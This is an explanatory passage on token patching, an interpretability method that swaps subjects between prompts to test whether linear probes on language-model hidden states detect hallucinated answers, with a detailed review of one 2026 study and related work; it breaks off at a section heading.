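# Token Patching: Swapping Words Between Prompts to Test What a Language Model's Internal States Track

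## Hidden states, probes and counterfactual inputs

Token patching is a method for testing which parts of a text affect a language model's internal state. A researcher replaces a span of words in one text with the matching span from another and runs the model again on the altered version. The researcher applies a small classifier to the model's internal state before and after the swap to test whether the state changes with the content. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the method under this name to study hallucinations, the plausible but false answers that language models sometimes produce.

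Suppose a model has answered "What is the capital of Connecticut?" with "It is Hartford." If a researcher changes "Connecticut" to "Vermont" and leaves the answer alone, the answer becomes false. The researcher then has to measure whether the numbers inside the model at the word "Hartford" now mark the answer as false.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they split text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for teaching non-experts how language models work, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and its layers then revise that vector one after another. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized model that recurs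 in the experiments below, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

Each layer does two things. Attention gathers information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. In the notation of *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l* is

$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\le i}^{(l-1)})\big)$$

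$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(a_i^{(l)})\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and Norm is a rescaling step. Both lines add to the existing vector, so information from lower layers can persist. The subscript $\le i$ matters for token patching because it means attention at position *i* draws only on that position and earlier ones.

The state at "Hartford" can therefore depend on "Connecticut", which comes earlier, and it may do so indirectly. For example, the state at the question mark might take in information about Connecticut at layer 5, and the state at "Hartford" might take it from there at layer 12. Information can't move from later words to earlier ones, so replacing "Hartford" leaves every hidden state in the question unchanged. Every state after "Connecticut" may change if a researcher replaces that word, though how much depends on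 the attention weights, which the model computes afresh for each text.

To write new text, the model converts the last layer's state into a probability for every possible next token. A test of hidden states can skip that step, because the researcher can feed in the finished question and answer as one text and read the states the model computes as it processes them.

### Linear probes

Thousands of numbers mean little to a human reader, so researchers train a probe: a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state. The usual choice is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant *b*:

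$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The second formula, the sigmoid, converts the score *s* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. For a probe that detects hallucinations, *p* is the estimated probability that the answer is false. The label is "hallucinated" when *p* is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when *s* is at least 0. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a score of −1 gives 0.27.

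The formula also implies that a probe can miss changes in the hidden state. When a change in the text turns *h* into *h′*, the score changes by $w \cdot (h' - h)$, so only movement along *w* affects it. The hidden state can move far in directions perpendicular to *w* without changing the verdict, so an unchanged verdict is weak evidence that the state did not change.

Training a probe means choosing *w* and *b* from labelled examples while the language model stays fixed. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) put questions with known answers to four models from the Mistral and Llama families and let them respond freely. For most datasets, a simple rule marked a response as correct if the known answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. On one dataset this rule marked correct answers as wrong, so they used a language model to mark the responses instead.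 They dropped refusals, saved the hidden states, and predicted the marks from them with logistic regression, the standard way of fitting the two formulas above. They chose the layer by its performance on held-out examples. A probe trained this way learns to predict the marks, including any mistaken ones. The marks apply only to the model that gave the responses, because another model may get different questions wrong.

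*Grounding Probes* (2026) argues for a linear classifier because a linear probe recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly. A probe with several layers can compute the answer itself, so its success would reveal less about the model. The evidence on whether linear probes perform worse is mixed. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), non-linear and linear probes differed by at most 0.01 on AUROC. AUROC, also written AUC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), however, small non-linear probes beat linear ones by 0.05 to 0.10. The linear baseline there was discriminant analysis, a different fitting method, which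 may explain part of the gap. A linear probe is still easier to reason about when its output flips.

### Exact answer tokens

To probe a long answer, researchers must choose which token to read. Earlier work mostly used the last token of the answer or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues instead looked at what they call the exact answer tokens, where a change would alter whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford". To find these tokens at scale, they searched each response for the known answer and, if that failed, used a language model to extract the short answer.

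The table gives the AUC of their probes at four positions. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, Winobias tests whether a model can tell which person a pronoun refers to, and Math consists of word problems.

| Token the probe reads | Mistral-7b-instruct: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math | Llama3-8b-instruct: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
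| Token before the last | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token scores highest in every column, though the margin varies from large (0.92 against 0.74 on Math for Mistral) to slight (0.83 against 0.81 on TriviaQA for Llama). Orgad and colleagues probed the states one token at a time and found a strong signal right after the question, a decline as the answer proceeds, a peak at the exact answer, and a smaller rise towards the end. Middle and later layers usually worked best. "Hartford" is the natural token to probe when swapping words in a question to see the effect.

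The same study found that these detectors generalize poorly to other datasets. The researchers trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer. A simpler detector, which uses only the raw scores the model gave its chosen answer tokens, did about as well in most cases. The probes beat it mainly when the training and test datasets required similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues concluded that the models encode several skill-specific notions of truth.

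Later work has mostly agreed that probes transfer poorly, with some exceptions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) confirms that linear probes generally fail on new tasks, and in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) none of the detectors beat chance outside their training data. The non-linear probes in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* did transfer, though modestly. Trained only on TriviaQA, they reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on another.

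*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) may reconcile these results. Probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another, while a probe trained on one special kind of lying scored about 0.28 on those five types, far worse than guessing. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. So a general direction may exist in the hidden states even where training on one dataset fails to find it. When a probe's output flips after a swap, the flip is evidence about the direction that probe learned from its training data, but may be only weak evidence about truthfulness in general.

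### Counterfactual inputs

A probe with an AUC of 0.85 clearly picks up something, but its accuracy on ordinary text does not show what. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, and that some of these will be spurious because a hidden state has so many dimensions. Experiments in *Probing the Probes* (2025) produced probes that classified accurately while relying entirely on spurious correlations.

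Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly without using its internal states. They passed each question through sBERT, a separate model with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on the output. On five hallucination datasets of short factual questions, the classifier reached AUROCs between about 0.67 and 0.83. It could use a question's topic and format, because Llama does better on some topics than others and better on yes/no questions than open ones.

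The highest of those scores came from ParaRel, a dataset of factual relations. A probe on Llama's own hidden states scored 0.89 there, only 0.06 more than the question-only classifier. When the researchers regrouped the data so that training and test questions came from different topics, the question-only classifier fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, which doubled the gap between them. Subtracting one score from the other only roughly separates the two kinds of information, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. Their probes read the hidden state before the model answered, but attention can carry the same information about topic forward to the answer tokens, so the concern also applies to probes that read those tokens.

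There is also evidence for a more general signal. Moreno Cencerrado (2025) and four co-authors trained linear probes on the model's hidden state after the question and before any answer. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted whether the model would answer correctly on quite different knowledge datasets, which a shortcut specific to one dataset would not easily explain. Both findings may be right, because a probe can combine a general signal with a dataset-specific shortcut, and its accuracy doesn't show how much each contributes.

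A counterfactual input helps to separate the mixture. It is one of a pair of texts that differ in only one chosen respect. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) includes the pair "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", each followed by the same instruction to choose from the same list of countries. Only the city changes, so any difference in the model's behaviour must come from it.

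Suppose three probes perform equally well on ordinary questions about capitals. The first depends on whether the answer fits the place in the question. The second depends only on the answer, and flags obscure names because the model is often wrong about obscure places. The third depends on the topic. Replacing "Connecticut" with "Vermont" while keeping "Hartford" should change the first probe's output. It should not change the second's, because the answer is the same, or the third's, because the question is still about a state capital. This one change separates the first probe from the other two, which no amount of testing on unaltered text is guaranteed to do. Telling the second from the third requires another pair of texts that differ in answer or topic.

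Sharkey and colleagues recommend counterfactual data for this reason, though they note that it must be more specialized than the data used in ordinary probing. They also point out that a probe can succeed on hidden states that have no causal connection to what the model goes on to write. If swapping words flips the probe's output, this shows that the words affected the state the probe reads, but not that the model uses that state.

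### Token patching and activation patching

The word "patching" covers two different interventions, and the difference lies in what the researcher alters.

In token patching, the researcher changes words in the text, for example replacing "Connecticut" with "Vermont" in "What is the capital of Connecticut? It is Hartford." The model then processes the new text from the beginning, and the probe reads the resulting state at "Hartford".

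In activation patching, the researcher overwrites part of the model's computation and leaves the text unchanged. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces one hidden state with the corresponding state saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris", that one state carried enough information to change the answer.

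Token patching changes the starting vector $h_i^{(0)}$ and lets every later computation follow from it. Activation patching sets $h_i^{(l)}$ at a chosen layer and position, so it affects only the computations after that point. The two methods are equivalent only when activation patching replaces the starting vectors of a span with those of another span of equal length. A token swap can show that a change of content affects the answer, and activation patching can help find the layers and positions through which that change passes.

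In the research literature, "patching" on its own usually means activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and list causal tracing and interchange intervention among its other names. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calls it a central experimental tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers often swap words in activation patching too, to create the second prompt before they patch. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replace "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", a step they call symmetric token replacement, and then copy activations between the runs.

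## How a token swap is carried out

Token patching needs a context sample, which is the question and answer that the researcher alters, and a patch sample, which supplies the replacement words. The researcher first trains the probe on unaltered questions and answers, then keeps it fixed so that its output can change only if the hidden state it reads changes.

### The procedure

Luo and colleagues describe the swap in a few sentences. Written out in full, it has eight steps:

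1. Choose a context sample in which the model's answer is factual.
2. Run the model on the question and answer together, and record the probe's label ("factual" or "hallucinated").
3. Draw a patch sample, which is another question from the data.
4. Locate the exact tokens: the subject in both questions, and the exact answer in the context sample.
5. Replace the subject of the context question with the subject of the patch question.
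6. Run the model on the altered question, followed by the original answer.
7. Apply the same probe at the same layer and the same token of the answer.
8. Compare the two labels. If they differ, the swap has flipped the verdict.

The verdict flips when the probe's score *s* is at least 0 in one run and below 0 in the other.

Luo and colleagues use the example question "What is the capital of South Carolina?" The answer begins "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education" and later mentions the South Carolina State House and the University of South Carolina. Suppose the patch sample is a question about the capital of North Dakota. After the swap, the text becomes "What is the capital of North Dakota? It is Columbia", followed by the rest of the old answer. The answer's wording is unchanged, but it is now false because the capital of North Dakota is Bismarck.

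Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probe's score at "Columbia" is −1.4 before the swap and 0.6 after it. The estimated probability that the answer is false rises from 0.20 to 0.65. This crosses the 0.5 threshold, so the label changes from "factual" to "hallucinated".

Step 6 involves some interpretation, because the paper says only that question tokens from the patch sample replace those in the context sample, not whether the answer stays fixed. Keeping the answer fixed is the natural reading, since the stated purpose is to introduce signs of hallucination. If the model answered the new question, it might well write "Bismarck", and the probe would have no false answer to detect.

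Comparing the two runs can also reveal programming errors. Attention doesn't use later positions, so the hidden states at "What is the capital of" should be the same in both runs, apart from rounding. If they differ, something other than the subject has changed.

### Why the original answer must be true

Luo and colleagues use only context samples with factual answers, so that they can attribute any change in the verdict to the swap. This also lets them predict which way the verdict should change, because a new subject will usually make a true answer false.

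When the original answer is false, swapping a word in the question may or may not make it true. For example, the extraction prompts include the question "Who invented the telephone?" with the wrong answer "Thomas Edison". Replacing "telephone" with "phonograph" makes the answer true, so a good probe should change its classification, but replacing it with "steam engine" leaves the answer false, so the classification should stay the same. A count of changed classifications over many such cases would be hard to interpret, because some changes would be correct and others would be errors.

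"Factual" here means that the answer is true, not that the probe labels it so. Even a good probe labels some true answers as hallucinated. If a swap then makes such an answer false, the probe's label can only flip to "factual", which is now wrong. Luo and colleagues count any change in the probe's prediction as a flip, and they don't mention excluding these cases. A researcher who saves the labels from before and after the swap, rather than just whether they differ, can count flips in each direction separately.

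Because of this restriction, the false answers in a token-patching test are not ones the model generated. A model asked for the capital of North Dakota would seldom write "Columbia", whereas the hallucinations in the probe's training data are answers the same model wrote. A probe could therefore detect one kind of error well and the other badly.

### Finding the exact tokens

Swapping the right words automatically requires a rule for which words matter. Luo and colleagues take theirs from frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes a situation by its participants and their roles. Core elements define the situation, and non-core elements add detail. In the South Carolina question, the core elements are the subject, "South Carolina", and the property, "capital". In the answer, the core element is "Columbia", and the remark about a hub for culture is non-core.

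GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, found these words. For each question and answer, one prompt asks for a core entity (the subject) and a relation (the property). The entity must be a specific named thing, and if there are several, GPT-4o should pick the one the answer mainly concerns. For "Who was the director of Finale?" the entity is "Finale" and the relation is "director". A second prompt asks for the short exact answer within the long one, whether or not it is correct. Both prompts tell GPT-4o to use only words from the text and to reply "NO ANSWER" if it is unsure.

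The program accepts a result only if it occurs in the original text. It tries each example up to five times and drops those that still fail. This follows the procedure of Orgad and colleagues, who drop failed extractions because they might coincide with wrong answers, and the probe could then learn to detect failed extractions instead of wrong answers.

Luo and colleagues checked GPT-4o's choices of span by hand and report an accuracy of 99.92% for subjects, 95.83% for properties and 96.62% for answers. A subject swap read at the exact answer needs two correct subject spans and one correct answer span. If errors are independent, about 96.5% of these swaps have every span right (0.9992² × 0.9662), compared with about 89% of property swaps.

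Properties are also harder to swap than subjects, which are normally a single name in one place. One worked example in the prompt is "What film, in production between 2007 and 2009, is directed by James Cameron ('Titanic')?" The expected relation, "film directed by", is split in the question, so a program that swaps it has to handle two separate pieces. The paper does not explain how. Even a one-word property may not fit its new sentence. For example, putting "director" into the South Carolina question gives "What is the director of South Carolina?" The flip rates in the study are for swapped subjects.

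Taking both the subject and the property from the same patch sample would avoid the poor fit but create another problem. "What is the director of Finale? It is Columbia" is clumsy but understandable, and the answer is plainly wrong because a city cannot direct a film. A probe could therefore flip without any information about who directed *Finale*. When only the state changes, "Columbia" is still the right kind of answer, so detecting the error requires knowledge of state capitals.

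### Where the probe reads

Luo and colleagues train probes at three positions in the answer: its final token (in the example, the end of "the University of South Carolina"), the last token of the exact answer ("Columbia"), and the token just before the exact answer ("is").

At each position they take one of two kinds of activation, the output of the layer's attention step or the output of its MLP. Each is a term that the layer adds to the token's vector, rather than the running total. The choice may matter little, since Orgad and colleagues found no significant differences between MLP outputs, attention heads and the running total in preliminary experiments. Three positions and two kinds of activation make six set-ups, each with its own probe at every layer.

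The position matters more, because it determines what a flip can mean. The state at "is" comes before "Columbia" and can't depend on it, so a probe reading there would give the same score if the next word were "Bismarck". A flip at "is" must therefore come from the new question, for instance because the model is less likely to know the answer, and not from Columbia being the wrong capital. Orgad and colleagues raise a related objection to probes that read the end of the prompt: the model may answer correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another, and a probe can't distinguish the two from the state before the answer.

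The state at "Columbia" can combine information from the new subject and the old answer, so it is the most direct place to test whether the two fit together. The final token's state can combine them too, but it can also include information from the rest of the answer after "Columbia".

### Faults in a swap

A swap should turn a true answer into a false one and change as little else as possible. It can fail in several ways, some of which are easy to miss when a program makes thousands of swaps.

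The old and new spans may differ in length, which shifts the tokens after them. Suppose the tokenizer makes one token of each word and punctuation mark. In "What is the capital of South Carolina? It is Columbia, a hub", the word "Columbia" is token 11. Replacing "South Carolina" with "Vermont" moves everything after it back one place, so "Columbia" becomes token 10 and the comma becomes token 11. A program that saved the number 11 would then compare "Columbia" in the old prompt with the comma in the new one, and the probe's output might flip for that reason alone.

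The remedy is to find the exact answer again in the altered text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the harder problem of averaging measurements over texts of different lengths. It labels spans by role, so "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, even though one has more words. Token patching with a probe needs only one label, for the token the probe reads.

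Relocating the token does not remove every effect of length. The distance from "capital" to "Columbia" also shrinks, from seven tokens to six, and attention can be sensitive to distance. A one-token difference is unlikely to matter much, but replacing "Chad" with "Saint Vincent and the Grenadines" changes the distance more. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* does not specify how it handles spans of unequal length.

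Some researchers avoid the problem by keeping the length fixed. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) changes facts or rules in reasoning problems while preserving format and length, so any change in the output can be traced to the changed information. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) replaces the subject with a meaningless placeholder such as "x", repeated until it has exactly as many tokens as the original. This works for a subject of any length but suits a different purpose, because the placeholder removes the information that made "Columbia" right without naming another U.S. state for which it is wrong.

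The replacement may be the wrong type of thing. If the patch sample is the question about *Finale*, the altered text is "What is the capital of Finale?" This has no answer, so "Columbia" is not false in the way it is for North Dakota. The probe may flip, but perhaps only because the text no longer makes sense. Matching replacements by broad type doesn't fully solve this, because St. Ives, a town in Cornwall, is a location like South Carolina but has no capital.

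The old answer may still be true after a swap. Another question in the extraction prompts asks which musical featured the song "The Street Where You Live", and the answer is *My Fair Lady*. If the replacement is "I Could Have Danced All Night", which is from the same show, the answer is still correct. A good probe's output should then stay the same, but this would count as a failure to respond to the swap. The risk is high for yes/no questions, and HotpotQA, one of the four datasets in the study, contains some. For example, the answer to "Are Lyon and Marseille in the same country?" is still "yes" if "Nice" replaces "Lyon".

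The original subject may also appear elsewhere in the text. The South Carolina answer names the state twice more, in the names of the State House and the university. After the swap, the question is about North Dakota, but the answer still names South Carolina. A probe at the final token might respond to this mismatch instead of the false capital. The repeated name could also make the error harder to detect, because it supplies the state for which "Columbia" is correct. A probe at "Columbia" avoids both problems here, since the repetitions come later and can't affect the model's internal state at that token. It would not avoid them if the answer began "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia".

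*On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) handles repetition by changing every mention of a name in the passage, the question and the expected answer. In token patching, that would mean editing the answer, which is meant to stay unchanged. It might also create new falsehoods, such as a North Dakota State House in Columbia. Shortening the answer to "It is Columbia" before both runs is cleaner, but the text is then shorter than those the probe was trained on, which matters most for a probe at the final token.

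After a swap, the prompt can still contain a clue to the original name, even if that name is not repeated. If "F. Scott Fitzgerald" replaces "James Cameron" in the film question, "Titanic" remains in brackets and still suggests Cameron. A search for repeated words would not find this clue.

### Random and matched patch samples

Luo and colleagues draw the patch sample at random and mention no matching by type or length. A random draw is easy to make, works on any dataset, and prevents the researcher from favouring replacements that are likely to produce a flip, but it also allows most of the faults above. A matched patch sample is one the researcher chooses to resemble the context sample, for instance by having a subject of the same type with the same number of tokens.

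In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) provide evidence on how much type matters. They altered the passages that question-answering systems were given, to see whether the systems would follow the new text or repeat what they had learned in training. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. They sorted names into five types (people, dates, numbers, organizations and locations) and chose replacements in several ways. Human annotators then rated 80 to 100 examples of each kind for whether the replacement was grammatical in its context.

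| Replacement | Share rated fluent |
|---|---|
| None (original text) | 98% |
| Same type, within a chosen range of popularity | 98% |
| Another name for the same thing | 86% |
| Same type, drawn at random from the dataset's answers | 84% |
| Different type, drawn at random from the dataset's answers | 16% |

The drop from 84% to 16% is far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. Longpre and colleagues replaced answers inside passages, so the percentages may not carry over to the subjects of questions. They also measured grammar, and a question such as "What is the capital of St. Ives?" is grammatical even though it makes little sense. Still, the ratings suggest that a random draw from a varied dataset will often produce text that no one would write. The problem should be smaller in a dataset whose questions mostly concern the same type of thing.

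The choice of patch sample also affects which explanations a flip can rule out. A probe that tracks only the topic could flip when a random swap inserts "Finale" and brings a film into the question, but it should not flip when a matched swap replaces "South Carolina" with "North Dakota". Therefore, only a flip after the matched swap is evidence that the probe tracks more than the topic.

Researchers need to take similar care with popularity. If a probe tends to label statements about obscure subjects as false, its output may change from true to false when a little-known subject replaces a famous one, whether or not the answer is still correct. Longpre and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia views, and a researcher could use the same measure to pair subjects that are about equally well known.

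The best patch samples ask for the same property as the context sample, because the program can then compare the two answer keys to check whether the old answer has become false. The key for "What is the capital of North Dakota?" is "Bismarck", which differs from the context sample's answer, "Columbia", so the swap is sound. If the two keys agree, as they do for two songs from *My Fair Lady*, the program can discard the pair. The comparison has to allow for alternative names, since "Holland" and "the Netherlands" may be the same answer. The program can't make this comparison with an unrelated patch sample, such as one about *Finale*, because there is no answer key for its capital.

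Matching also has drawbacks. Many trivia questions have no close match in their dataset, so a strict rule discards much of the data and leaves mostly questions that follow a template. Zhang and Nanda required prompts of similar meaning and equal length for a different kind of patching, and built a set of 145 pairs for their tests of factual recall. Similar subjects are also more likely to share an answer, so comparing the keys matters more.

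Drawing at random from a restricted pool keeps much of the benefit of both approaches. For the South Carolina question, the pool would be the other states whose names have the same number of tokens, each with a known capital other than Columbia. Drawing several patch samples for each context sample would show whether the verdict depends on which state is drawn.

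## The hallucination study that introduced the test

Probes can detect many false answers, but their accuracy does not show which part of the text supplies the evidence. At the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Luo and colleagues proposed two sources. In question-anchored cases, the probe relies on information that flows from the question to the answer, such as the fact that the question is about South Carolina. In answer-anchored cases, the evidence comes from the answer alone. The researchers sorted cases into these groups with attention knockout, which blocks the flow from the question, and then used token patching to test whether the groups also respond differently to a changed question.

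### Saliency scores

The hypothesis came from saliency analysis, a way of estimating how strongly each part of a computation influences a result. The parts in this case are attention weights. If $A^l(i,j)$ is the weight with which position *i* draws on position *j* in layer *l*, its saliency is

$$S^l(i,j) = \left| A^l(i,j)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^l(i,j)} \right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss, which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The derivative measures how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, so multiplying it by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much removing the connection would change the loss. Each layer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, and Luo and colleagues averaged over them. They looked at the flow from the exact question tokens to the exact answer tokens, and at all the flow out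 of the exact question tokens.

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, the scores formed two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. Luo's team took this as a sign that some verdicts depend heavily on the question and others hardly at all.

The formula allows a less interesting explanation. Let *z* be 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one. For a logistic probe with score *s* and probability *p*, the derivative splits into two factors:

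$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^l(i,j)} = (p - z)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^l(i,j)}$$

The derivative of *s* measures how much the connection affects the probe's score, while *p* − *z* is the probe's error. Suppose the question affects the score equally in two cases, both with true answers, and the probe gives *p* = 0.02 in one and *p* = 0.90 in the other. The saliency is then 45 times higher in the case the probe got wrong. A peak near zero could therefore consist largely of cases where the probe was confidently right. Using the derivative of *s* alone would avoid this problem. The study uses the two peaks to motivate further experiments, which is reasonable, but they are weak evidence for two mechanisms.

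### Models, datasets and probes

The experiments cover 12 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Six are base models, trained only to continue text: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, and versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B. Four are models from the same families tuned to follow instructions. The other two, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, are reasoning models.

Besides TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the researchers used PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They drew 2,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples at random from each dataset and left out refusals. The probes are logistic regressions with default settings. In Llama-3-8B, a probe fits 4,096 weights to 2,000 examples, so its scores on new cases are probably fairly noisy. The noise matters later, when the analysis depends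 on which side of a threshold a score falls.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout leaves the text alone and cuts some of the connections between its tokens. For a probe on layer *k*, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and answer, and record the probe's label.
2. Run the model again on the same text. In every layer from 1 to *k*, set to zero the attention weights from all later positions to the exact question tokens.
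3. Apply the same probe to the new hidden state.
4. If the label has changed, call the case question-anchored. If it has not, call it answer-anchored.

In the South Carolina example, the blocked tokens are "capital" and "South Carolina". The model still computes hidden states for these words, but no later position can use them. The block has to cover every layer and every later position because information about South Carolina could otherwise reach "Columbia" indirectly, for instance through the question mark.

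The answer can still draw on "What is the", "of" and the question mark, so the second run resembles a question with its important words missing. The word "Columbia", which the model originally wrote because of the question, also stays in place. Knockout removes the question's influence on the later hidden states but keeps its influence on word choice.

Earlier research by Geva and colleagues explains why knockout should have an effect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their account of how models recall facts as three steps, the second of which knockout interrupts. First, early layers gather learned information about the subject at the subject's tokens. Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the position where the model will write the answer. Finally, the upper layers pick out the attribute the question asks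 for.

Luo and colleagues plot the average change in the probe's probability at each layer for all 12 models. The change is large for the question-anchored group and close to zero for the answer-anchored group. The lower limits of the charts' scales range from −60 to −100 percentage points, which roughly indicates the size of the largest average changes.

They also blocked randomly chosen question tokens in the six base models. Both groups then changed by similar, much smaller amounts, on charts whose scales reach only −10 to −30 points. Since blocking random tokens has little effect, the probe does seem to depend mostly on information from the subject and property.

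However, part of the gap between the groups in the main charts comes from how the groups are defined. A case counts as question-anchored only if knockout moves its probability across 0.5, so that group must show larger changes on average. A fairer test needs a different intervention, which token patching provides.

### Results of the token swaps

Luo and colleagues counted how often swapping the subject changed the probe's label, using the layer where each model's probe worked best. Labels flipped more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones across the models and datasets. Within each group, swapping the subject flipped more labels than swapping random tokens.

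The rates appear only as bars in charts, without printed values, so the ordering is more reliable than any number read from them. The coverage is also narrower than the total of 12 models suggests:

| Intervention | Models with published results | Question-anchored cases | Answer-anchored cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the exact question tokens | All 12 | Large change in probability | Almost no change |
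| Block random question tokens | 6 base models | Small change | Small change |
| Swap the subject | 6 base models | Higher flip rate | Lower flip rate |
| Swap random tokens | 6 base models | Fewer flips than the subject swap | Fewer flips than the subject swap |
| Remove the question | 6 base models | Large change in probability | Little change |

The detailed charts give random-token rates for only one of the six probe set-ups, the MLP output at the last exact answer token. For the other five, readers can compare the two groups but can't tell how much of each rate comes merely from changing the text.

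In the two smallest models, the charts for probes at the token just before the exact answer have scales that stop at 40% or 50%, compared with 60% or 80% at the other two positions, so flips were probably less common there. They still occurred, and Luo and colleagues report consistent trends in all six set-ups. Because this token comes before the exact answer, a flip there must come from the new question alone. At least part of what makes a case question-anchored therefore does not depend on checking the answer against the question.

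Even in the answer-anchored group, subject swaps flipped more labels than random swaps, so these verdicts depend somewhat on what the question is about. A verdict can survive knockout but still change after a swap, perhaps because knockout removes the subject while a swap supplies a conflicting one. For example, "It is Columbia" may look plausible when the hidden states contain no information about which U.S. state the question concerns, but implausible when they contain information about North Dakota.

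### Removing the question

If answer-anchored verdicts don't need the question, they should stay the same without it. To test this, Luo and colleagues ran the model on the answer alone and gave the resulting hidden states to the original probe. The probe's probability changed substantially in question-anchored cases and stayed nearly constant in answer-anchored ones. They conclude that the answer-anchored signal comes mainly from the answer itself.

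This test goes further than knockout because it also removes the question's less important words. But many answers repeat the question, which weakens the test. One of the study's extraction prompts includes the answer "The telephone was invented by Thomas Edison in the 19th century." From that sentence alone, a reader can infer the question and tell that the answer is wrong. A probe at "Edison" could depend entirely on whether Edison fits the telephone and still count as answer-anchored, since neither knockout nor the answer-only test affects the mention of the telephone in the answer. This could not happen with "It is Columbia", which doesn't repeat the question.

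When the answer repeats the subject before the exact answer tokens, a stable verdict may mean only that the model had a second copy of the subject to use. If the answer doesn't repeat the subject there, the evidence must lie in the exact answer or its phrasing. Separate results for these two cases would show how much of the answer-anchored group depends on repetition, but the study doesn't report them.

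Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, trained detectors on several kinds of internal signal from Qwen3.5-9B. They found that the usable signal is concentrated in the answer, even when the model is also given a source passage. This finding fits both proposed sources of the signal, because the hidden states at the answer can already contain information from the question. Classifiers they trained on the text alone came within a few points of the full detector on familiar datasets, but did much worse on the hardest new ones. Some of what a probe finds in an answer may therefore be visible in its wording.

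### Accuracy, popularity and detection

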